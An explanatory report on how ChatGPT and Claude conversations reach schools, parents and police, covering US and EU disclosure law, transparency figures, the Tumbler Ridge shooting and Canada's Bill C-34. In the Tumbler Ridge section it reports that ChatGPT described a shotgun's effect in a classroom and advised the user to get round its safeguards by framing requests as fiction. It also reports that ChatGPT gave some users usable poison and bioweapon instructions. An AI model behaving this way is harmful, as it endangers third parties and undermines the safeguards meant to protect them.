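### How alerts travel in schools

Many American schools monitor the accounts and devices they give to students. One vendor, Gaggle, scans school email, documents and chats for signs of self-harm, violence and bullying. Another, GoGuardian, works mainly through the browser, and its Beacon product looks for signs of suicide risk in what students search for and write. A student who types something alarming into a chatbot on a school laptop can therefore set off an alert even if the chatbot's maker never flags the message.

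A human reviewer at Gaggle usually checks what the software flags before the school hears about it. Less urgent cases go to the officials the school has named, often a principal or a counselor. If a threat seems imminent, Gaggle phones those officials, even at night, and if nobody answers it may ask police to check on the student. GoGuardian also lets schools choose who gets its alerts, and some schools pay for people to review the alerts around the clock. The officials then decide whether to talk to the student, call the parents or involve police.

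When a school has a police officer in the building, an alert can reach police in fewer steps. In the fall of 2025, a 13-year-old in DeLand, Florida, used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in the middle of class. Gaggle flagged it, and an officer at the school responded. The boy said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him, but deputies arrested him. Other alerts have led to arrests that families say were wrongful.

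A student at a public school has some rights that a ChatGPT customer lacks, because the school is part of the state. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must tell a student what they are accused of, explain the evidence and hear their side, normally before even a short suspension. Under a federal law on education records, parents can also inspect the records a school keeps about their child, ask the school to correct them, and demand a hearing if it refuses. The law would plausibly cover an alert that the school stores under a student's name, but it excludes records that a school's own police unit creates for law enforcement.

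Universities that buy ChatGPT Edu get the same Compliance Platform as businesses, so students who use a university account should expect that administrators can retrieve their conversations.

### What OpenAI tells parents

Parents see far less than employers do. A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, but this doesn't let them read the conversations. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three situations in which OpenAI may alert the parent. Trained reviewers may have identified a serious self-harm concern or behavior that may be associated with disordered eating, or OpenAI may have deactivated the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. OpenAI added the deactivation alert in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). It is also working on alerts for accounts that it pauses because a teenager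 repeatedly discusses violence, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

The alert briefly describes the type of concern but never includes a transcript, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide one. If a 15-year-old had typed Nora's message about a classmate and lost the account, the parents would learn that the deactivation had to do with violence, but not that their child had written "I could kill him" in the middle of a complaint. This protects the teenager's privacy, but the parents have only OpenAI's label and whatever their child tells them. For alerts about self-harm and eating disorders, a trained reviewer confirms the concern before the alert goes out. For alerts about deactivated accounts, OpenAI says only that the review process "may differ".

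Either side can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, the parent gets a notice and the safety alerts stop.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a statement is.

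OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. OpenAI's help page gives a delay of up to a few hours after linking. If the testers waited a day or more on each new account, that delay can't explain the silence, and a parent who links accounts during a crisis may be relying on something that isn't working yet. (Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so it has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.)

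### Trusted contacts for adults

Adults can arrange something similar for themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, which lets a user name one adult to be alerted if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to have reviewed within an hour. If the reviewers also find a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without details of the chat.

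This comes closer to due process than most handling of flagged conversations. The user chose the recipient in advance, hears about the alert before it goes out and can act first. A person also checks the software's judgment. But the feature covers only self-harm, so Nora's threat against Paul wouldn't trigger it. It also works only on personal accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. On an employer's account, the security team might read the messages of a worker in crisis, who couldn't use the feature to have a friend alerted.

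ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature helps only people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer set up a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature wasn't yet available in voice mode. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

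Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a bot could persuade people to sign up if they already believe they are a burden to others. These may be the people who most need someone to check on them.

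### Whether self-harm cases still stay away from police

Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI might refer imminent threats against others to police, but its *Helping people when they need it most* stated that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) repeated this in September and gave privacy as the reason.

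The word "currently" left room for change, and OpenAI soon raised a possible exception for teenagers. In *Introducing parental controls*, also from September 2025, the company wrote that it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. It promised to share only what emergency responders needed.

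OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew the 2025 statement in its 2026 documents. In its April account of the review process, the company mentioned police reports only for danger to others. For self-harm, it described crisis resources and encouragement to seek help. Its help page for parents tells them to call emergency services if their child faces an immediate threat, and doesn't mention OpenAI making that call. OpenAI probably still doesn't refer adults to police over self-harm. Its policy for teenagers is less clear, because the company hasn't said in these documents whether it adopted the exception it was considering.

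OpenAI's policy doesn't bind anyone else who can read the conversation. If a student writes about suicide to ChatGPT at home, on a personal account linked to a parent's, the parent might get an alert. If the same student writes it on a school laptop at midnight, the monitoring vendor may be the first to notice, and a police officer may be the first person to come to the student's home.

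## How conversations reach the police

The company that runs a chatbot can give a conversation directly to the police, without a school or employer being involved. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse and to comply with subpoenas, court orders and warrants. It also lets them disclose a conversation voluntarily in an emergency. European law requires them to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Nora's message doesn't involve child abuse, but it could reach the police under any of the other rules, depending on where she lives.

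### Mandatory reports of child sexual abuse

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*) requires a provider that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. In May 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. It also raised the fines, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report can now be fined up to $850,000 for the first failure and $1 million for each later one, up from $150,000 and $300,000.

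The law doesn't require anyone to look for this material, but a company that finds it must report it. A company that never scans uploads may therefore have little to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both scan by choice.

The provider decides how much to put in a report, which may include the user's email and network addresses, the user's location, the images and the complete conversation. NCMEC reviews the report and must then make it available to at least one law enforcement agency, in the United States or abroad. This duty covers "each report", so a mistaken one presumably reaches the police too.

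A provider that submits a report must also preserve its contents for a year. Section 2258A doesn't require the provider, NCMEC or the police to tell the user about the report. Police may show it to a defendant in a criminal case, but if a classifier wrongly flags a harmless family photo and nobody brings charges, the parent who uploaded the photo might never find out.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* puts the company's reports to NCMEC at 126,597 for January to June 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. (These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254.)

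Anthropic counted 5,005 pieces of reported content in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half. Reports and pieces of content are different units, so it isn't clear how steep the rise into 2026 was. Better detection may also explain part of the rise, since in early 2025 Anthropic described only matching against known images and added classifiers later. None of these figures shows how many reports were correct.

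### Voluntary disclosure in an emergency

For everything else, the Stored Communications Act forbids a company that offers an electronic communication service to the public from knowingly divulging the contents of stored messages, according to the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (2023). The same section lists exceptions.

According to the text on FindLaw, the emergency exception lets a provider disclose messages to a government body if the provider believes "in good faith" that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay".

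This test depends on what the provider honestly believes. The provider doesn't have to be right or have evidence that would satisfy a judge. If OpenAI's reviewers sincerely conclude that Nora is about to attack Paul, the disclosure is lawful even if she was only venting. The disclosure is unlawful if they conclude that she was venting but report her anyway to be safe.

The exception also requires a danger of death or serious injury, so a threat to scratch Paul's car wouldn't count. If the danger is months away, police probably have time to get a warrant. The provider may disclose only communications "relating to the emergency", which would plausibly cover the complaint letter but not Nora's questions about a rash last spring.

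The danger can be to "any person", including the user, so the act would have allowed OpenAI to refer suicidal users to police in 2025. Its decision not to was company policy. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so a provider that sees an emergency may decide not to report it.

Sometimes police learn of the danger first and ask OpenAI for the data. OpenAI requires the officer to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for legal process, and say how the data would help avert the harm (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI refers a case on its own initiative, it both gathers the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

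Two other exceptions in the U.S. Code (2010) probably don't fit Nora's case. A provider may disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, but her threat is against Paul, not the provider. It may also give police messages that it "inadvertently obtained" and that appear to relate to a crime, but a company that scans its traffic for threats would struggle to argue that it found one by accident.

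A user can sue over a knowing or intentional violation of the act and recover at least $1,000, according to the U.S. Code. However, the act protects providers from lawsuits over disclosures it authorizes. Nora would probably have to prove that the company didn't really believe there was an emergency, and most of the evidence for that would be in the company's files.

Anthropic's policy waives the need for legal process when an emergency "may result in imminent physical harm or death", and does not require the harm to be serious. If the act applies to Claude, Anthropic must still meet the stricter statutory test.

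The website Tech Jack Solutions, citing other reviews of the policy, reports that Anthropic's privacy policy of July 8, 2026 lets the company share conversations with police on its own initiative if it has a "good faith belief". The site says the change covers personal accounts but not business ones. Its report leaves unclear whether Anthropic limits the clause to emergencies.

### What police can demand

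If the provider doesn't hand over a conversation voluntarily, police can use legal process to get it. Section 2703 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out what police can obtain with each type of legal process. The table shows how OpenAI applies these rules, including where it requires more than the statute does before it releases conversations.

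| Instrument | Who issues or approves it | What police must show | What they can get from OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subpoena | A grand jury, court or authorized agency, usually without a judge's review | Usually relevance to the investigation | Name, address, phone number, network address, session times, payment details |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material | Other account records, but no conversations |
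| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Prompts, answers and uploaded files, as well as account records |

Suppose Nora shares a link to her chat, and a stranger who opens it takes a screenshot to the police. The police now have her words but don't know who she is. They could get her name and payment card number with a subpoena, but they would need a warrant to find out whether she has written about Paul before.

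The statute itself is less protective. Under a rule from 1986, police need a warrant for messages stored for 180 days or less, but if they notify the customer, they can get older ones with a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order, both of which are easier to obtain than a warrant. They can use the same two options for contents held by a remote computing service, roughly a company that stores or processes data for its customers.

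OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for conversations of any age. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) describes this as the standard position of technology companies since *Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision on the constitutional protection of email. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but doesn't say which of these it requires for conversations.

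The procedure for obtaining user data depends on where the user lives. OpenAI's Irish company provides ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires Irish police to bring a judge's order before it releases any user data, even a name. German police, for example, would normally have to go through government channels to obtain Irish legal process. OpenAI may sometimes respond directly to foreign legal process if that is consistent with the relevant laws and human rights norms.

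Nora might delete her chat while police apply for a warrant. Section 2703(f) lets them send the provider a preservation request in the meantime. The provider must then copy what it already has and keep the copy for 90 days, and police can renew the request for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval, and the section sets no standard of evidence, but they can't read the copy until they return with the right legal process.

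OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, so a preservation request can save the chat only if it arrives before the chat is erased.

### Whether the US act covers chatbots

The ban on disclosure and the rules for subpoenas and warrants protect a user only if the Stored Communications Act covers her provider. According to Lawfare, the act covers electronic communication services, which are essentially services that let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services. Courts don't appear to have settled whether a chatbot belongs in either category.

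Pfefferkorn argued in March 2026 that AI companies fit at least one of the act's definitions, while acknowledging that courts had not yet had the chance to apply them to the companies' products. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search terms and entries in online forms, which are much like chatbot prompts, as "contents".

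Some evidence suggests that the federal government agrees. A Homeland Security agent who applied for a warrant to OpenAI cited the act in the supporting affidavit, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. The FBI also obtained a suspect's Grok prompts with a warrant, but it remains sealed, so the public can't check whether it relied on the act. Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are "likely" to fall into both categories.

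A California case points the other way. Adrian Pina, awaiting trial for the murder of his brother, sought the brother's social media messages from Meta and Snap. In a 2024 opinion, a state appeals court held that the act didn't restrict the two companies, because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. The act's rules for remote computing support a similar distinction, since they apply only if the provider isn't authorized to access the contents for anything beyond storage and processing.

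EFF, a digital rights group, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla in asking the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. They argue that people can reasonably expect privacy even though a provider can open their messages.

The same reasoning could exclude AI companies that train models on users' chats. If the act didn't apply to them, they could give Nora's message to police without believing in an emergency at all. Their own promises and other privacy laws would still restrict them, and police would still face the constitutional limits on searches. (Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, note that the Supreme Court's latest decision on those limits, in June 2026, never mentions AI.)

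In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect material that a criminal defendant had generated with a consumer AI tool, according to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026). The ruling concerns whether a defendant can keep such material out of a case, so it too leaves open what a provider may volunteer.

### The European duty to report threats to life

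Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users give them. If a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a past, ongoing or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. It must also give them all the relevant information it has. A service that can't tell which country is involved must inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

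Article 18 is stricter than US law, which lets a provider decide whether to report. It also sets a lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI's policy of notifying police about an "imminent and credible" risk. Information suggesting that Nora will probably attack Paul next year could meet Article 18's threshold but not OpenAI's, because the article doesn't require the danger to be imminent. However, it requires a suspected crime, so it generally wouldn't cover a user who is a danger only to themselves.

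The Digital Services Act doesn't require providers to monitor everything their users write. But a company that scans conversations will find more to report, as with child abuse reports in the United States.

It is less clear how much of a chatbot counts as hosting. Anthropic says that only "certain features" of Claude.ai fall within the act. Shared chats are an obvious candidate, because the provider stores them at the user's request so that other people can read them. A private chat is harder to classify, because the provider stores it mainly as part of a service that generates answers. If storing Nora's private chat isn't hosting, Article 18 doesn't require a report, and a provider that wants to make one needs another legal basis under European privacy law.

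### Requests from governments and referrals by OpenAI

Both companies publish counts of government requests. Content requests are for conversations and files, while non-content requests are for details such as names and payment information. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
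| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-content | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
| Content | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
| Emergency | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 |
| Preservation | Not listed | Not listed | 7 |

Requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled from one half-year to the next, and requests for non-content data almost tripled. The totals are still small for a company whose weekly users make up more than a tenth of the world's population, and Pfefferkorn calls the number of demands "shockingly minuscule". Anthropic says it received one request in the second half of 2024 and provided no data.

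OpenAI received ten emergency requests from police in late 2025 and disclosed data in response to only one. It doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing for the other nine, but it may have doubted that there was an emergency or had no data about the person.

One request can cover several people. The two content requests to Anthropic concerned eight accounts, and the seven preservation requests concerned 29. In July 2026 the company's transparency page did not yet list a report on government requests for the first half of the year.

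Both companies list US national security requests as a separate category and report them only in ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which publishes its figure after a year's delay, received between 0 and 99 in 2024.

These counts cover only government requests, so they exclude the companies' own referrals. If OpenAI reported Nora to the police, her case wouldn't appear in the table. It might appear later if the police followed up with a warrant, but as an ordinary content request.

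OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, exceeding the 174 content and emergency requests it received in the previous six months. Rijo notes that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests.

In one case that OpenAI cited, the company told the FBI about a user in Brazil, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The user's lawyer argues that OpenAI supplied only his questions, without ChatGPT's answers. Such omissions can matter. If a report on Nora quoted only her threat, the police wouldn't know that she was drafting a complaint.

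OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The report is supposed to explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence, and to include "relevant data". According to Rijo, OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country. Anthropic gives no number for referrals on its transparency page, although it reported the Florida woman whose case is now in court.

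### When users find out

US law rarely requires the government to tell people that it has obtained their data. Police don't have to notify the user when they get conversations with a warrant, or when they get only account records. They must give notice if they use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order to get conversations, but they can delay the notice for up to 90 days and then extend the delay. When the delay ends, they must send the user a copy of the demand and describe the nature of the inquiry.

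OpenAI and Anthropic promise more than this. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids it. It may also withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as when notice could endanger someone in an emergency or when somebody may have broken into the account. Advance notice is much more useful to Nora than a message afterward, because it gives her a chance to find a lawyer and try to challenge the demand. For preservation requests, OpenAI says only that it "may" tell the user.

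Anthropic also promises to notify users, except when the law forbids it, in an emergency, or when a child is at risk. If police want data from a business account, Anthropic generally asks them to contact the business first, so Nora's employer might learn of the investigation before she does.

Police can override these promises with a court gag order, which forbids the provider to tell anyone about the demand. Under the U.S. Code, the court must grant the order if it finds reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt the suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardize the investigation or unduly delay a trial. The fear that Nora would delete her chats is a weak reason if the provider has already preserved them. But the last ground is broad enough to cover many other arguments, and the statute sets no maximum length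 for the order. OpenAI promises to notify the user once a gag order expires. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention delayed notice.

Both promises apply when a government asks for data, so neither covers a referral, which the company starts itself. If OpenAI decides that Nora is dangerous and reports her, she may first hear about it from a police officer.

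## The case for reporting threats earlier

US law usually lets companies decide whether to tell police about a threat. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to report a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months later, she killed eight people. Her case is now the main example for people who think companies should report threats earlier and shouldn't decide alone not to tell police.

### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

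OpenAI's abuse detection flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Giansante (2026) writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, an opinion piece for a Canadian internet law clinic, that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

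OpenAI's employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI considered referring the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it found no credible or imminent planning. It banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

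After the ban, she got back into ChatGPT with a second account, and Giansante writes that she used "various accounts."

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Police alleged that she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the attack. The Wall Street Journal made the earlier flag public later that month.

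By February 26, OpenAI was saying that it had since changed its policies and would have sent her messages to police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In an open letter to the Canadian government, the company also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to apologize to the town.

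OpenAI said this after it knew how the case had ended. A fairer test of the new policies would be to count how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. The company's first report on violence cases, promised for early 2027, would be a good place to publish both numbers.

### How OpenAI's referral test changed

In April 2026 OpenAI still described its threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is barely different from its earlier wording. But it now expects different evidence. The company calls its criteria flexible because a user who is about to carry out an attack "may not explicitly discuss the target, means, and timing".

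A checklist of target, means and timing works less well for reviewing chats than for detective work, where the detective can ask about whatever is missing. Somebody planning an attack has no reason to give ChatGPT the whole plan. They might ask about a weapon in March and a building in May, and never mention the date because they don't need help with it. A reviewer who waits for all three elements will miss anyone who wants help with only one.

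Nora's message ("I could kill him. I know where he parks.") gives a target and a place, but no weapon or time. With a strict checklist, a reviewer could dismiss it for that reason alone. Under flexible criteria, the reviewer has to decide whether her other chats make up for the missing details. These criteria now make OpenAI more likely to catch a careful planner, but also more likely to report Nora.

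Fiction makes the judgment harder. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction (cited in The Canadian Press, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If the chats OpenAI flagged were like this, its reviewers may have been looking at what seemed to be a short story. A checklist wouldn't have helped them, because a fictional attack can also have a target, a weapon and a date.

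The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle to earlier reporting than the checklist. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar in June, and she attacked in February. If she had no plan in June, the danger wasn't imminent under either version of the test. OpenAI says it would now refer the account, so either it reads "imminent" more loosely than before or the chats contained something it hasn't made public. People who want earlier reports would presumably welcome a looser reading, but OpenAI hasn't explained how loosely it reads the word.

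### Why a company shouldn't decide alone

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has said that OpenAI had a chance to notify the authorities and possibly prevent the killings. He also called it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report such concerns, according to Giansante. His objection to companies deciding alone would apply even if OpenAI's reviewers had interpreted the messages as well as anyone could.

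The reviewers had only the chats. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with police, and after the attack the authorities looked into her access to weapons at home. An officer who knew either of these things might have read the same messages differently. When a company dismisses a threat as too vague, it is weighing one piece of evidence without knowing what other evidence exists. It can't ask police what they know without disclosing which user it is worried about.

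A ban doesn't fill this gap, because it enforces the company's rules but does little to protect anyone outside the company. It can even make things worse by alerting the user that somebody has noticed. The user may then move to a new account or a rival chatbot, where nobody knows about the earlier messages.

Supporters of earlier reporting also object that the company faces few consequences for a wrong decision. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient seriously threatens somebody. Giansante argues that no institution should set its own reporting standards when public safety is at risk. As long as AI companies do so and face no penalty for mistakes, she expects their incentives to "favour inaction". MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) quotes a broader complaint from a witness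 who supported Canada's online safety bill and told a parliamentary committee that "twenty years of Big Tech’s self regulation have failed".

Companies could report threats earlier without sending every flag to the police. In late February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, met Altman, and they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. Such a panel would take the decision away from the company while still filtering out people like Nora. But more strangers would read private conversations, including many that nobody reports. When Giansante wrote in May, OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for meeting the commitments in its letter.

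### The unreported questions about poisons and bioweapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a similar case at OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, "hundreds" of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. ChatGPT gave some of them answers that a high school student could follow, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026).

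OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it refers such questions to police when it considers them a credible real-world danger. It evidently decided that these users weren't dangerous enough to refer.

In one respect, these cases support earlier reporting better than Tumbler Ridge does, because some of the banned users may have left with working instructions. A ban stops someone from using the chatbot but doesn't remove the answers they already have.

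In another way, these cases support earlier reporting less well. A question about poison usually names no victim, and the people who ask include crime writers, students and the morbidly curious. (OpenAI banned these users, so presumably many of them had more than idle curiosity.) A police officer who learns only that someone in town asked how to make a poison has little to investigate.

The severity of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a user will try to poison a spouse, most people would probably think a police visit excessive. The same chance of a biological attack that could kill thousands is much more alarming. A company that considers only whether a danger is imminent and credible would probably report neither user.

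### How far the comparison with therapists goes

The best-known legal precedent for a duty to act on a threat is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' lawsuit, the psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers did so, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to destroy the therapy notes and take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

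In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the victim or call the police. The law doesn't normally make people responsible for controlling what others do, but the court found that the special relationship between therapist and patient created an exception. It wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," so a therapist might have to break confidentiality to protect others.

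This reasoning partly applies to AI companies. Like a therapist, OpenAI can learn in private that one person may be about to hurt another, who doesn't know about the danger and can't take precautions.

But a therapist knows the patient. If Nora told her therapist that she could kill Paul, the therapist could ask whether she meant it, watch her reaction and compare it with how she had talked about him over the past year. An OpenAI reviewer can't ask her anything and may not know whether Paul exists. The reviewer does have her exact words, possibly months of them, and people may type things they would never say to a therapist. But more text doesn't settle whether she means it, as asking her might.

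The defense and its supporters raised a similar objection in *Tarasoff*, arguing that therapists can't reliably predict violence. The court answered that it expected only the reasonable skill that members of the profession ordinarily show, not perfect predictions. Therapists have licenses, training and shared standards that a judge can measure them against. People who review chats have no comparable profession, and OpenAI hasn't published its "structured criteria" for assessing risk. Somebody would have to write a public standard before a court could fairly judge a reviewer's work. A court would also have to decide whether a company has a special relationship with each of its hundreds of millions of users.

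Poddar's psychologist told the police, but that didn't save Tarasoff. The most obvious failure was that nobody warned her. A duty modeled on her case might therefore require OpenAI to warn Paul as well as report Nora, but the company may know little more about him than his first name.

A later California statute narrowed the duty to serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The table shows how that rule and three others apply to Nora's message.

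| Rule | What triggers a report or other action | Result for Nora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's test in June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm | Probably no report, because she describes no plan |
| OpenAI's test since 2026 | Imminent and credible risk, even if target, means or timing is missing | Possible report, depending on her other chats |
| California's rule for therapists | Serious threat of violence against an identifiable victim | Duty to act if the threat is serious, even without a date |
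| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for hosting services | Suspicion of a likely crime that threatens life or safety | Report only if the provider suspects that she will attack him |

The therapists' rule fits Nora better than it fits Van Rootselaar. Nora named a real man, while Giansante describes the Tumbler Ridge chats as scenarios involving gun violence, not as threats against a particular person. Applied to AI companies, California's rule could have led to a report on Nora and none on Van Rootselaar. Anyone who wants the law to catch the next Van Rootselaar needs a broader duty than therapists have, for reviewers who know much less about the person. (Researchers also dispute whether the therapists' duty has prevented killings.)

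### What Canadian law would require

The Canadian government's main response is Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), introduced on June 10, 2026. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, and then direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. If the law covered Nora's chatbot, it might respond to "I could kill him" by giving her the number of a crisis line instead of suggesting a better closing line.

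The bill as introduced doesn't require the company to notify police. The company would have to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, information about the criteria "if any" that it uses to decide when to notify police about a risk of death or serious injury. Because of the words "if any", a company could apparently comply by reporting that it has no criteria. The company would also have to disclose how many times it had notified police, which forces and in what circumstances.

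The company would have to publish these disclosures in a safety plan, leaving out anything that could harm a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* suggests that the public could then presumably decide what the reporting obligations should be. That is a slow way to establish a duty to report, but it would give Canadians figures that OpenAI hasn't provided, such as the number of referrals to each police force.

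A stricter duty could still follow without a new act. The bill would let the government or the Commission require further measures for cases where a user expresses an intention to kill, and these could plausibly include a police report. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission (Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

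On December 5, 2026, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had brought up Tumbler Ridge while speaking to the committee about online hate. He said that if platforms couldn't meet a minimum standard, "we have a hell of a problem as a society". He also said he was open to amendments, which the government has the majority to pass or block. But MediaPolicy.ca expects the main arguments to be about the definition of hate and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

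Even if the bill passes early in 2027, the disclosures may take much longer. A Conservative member of Parliament, citing government estimates, said the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to get its members, rules and guidance in place (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*).

The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June, although it fell short of what the province had asked for. In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies, and pointed to C-34.

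Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the Criminal Code doesn't need changing. He expects C-34 to make cases against AI companies easier to argue, because it would define their legal responsibilities. But those responsibilities mostly concern what the chatbot tells the user, so a company could meet all of them without reporting a threat.

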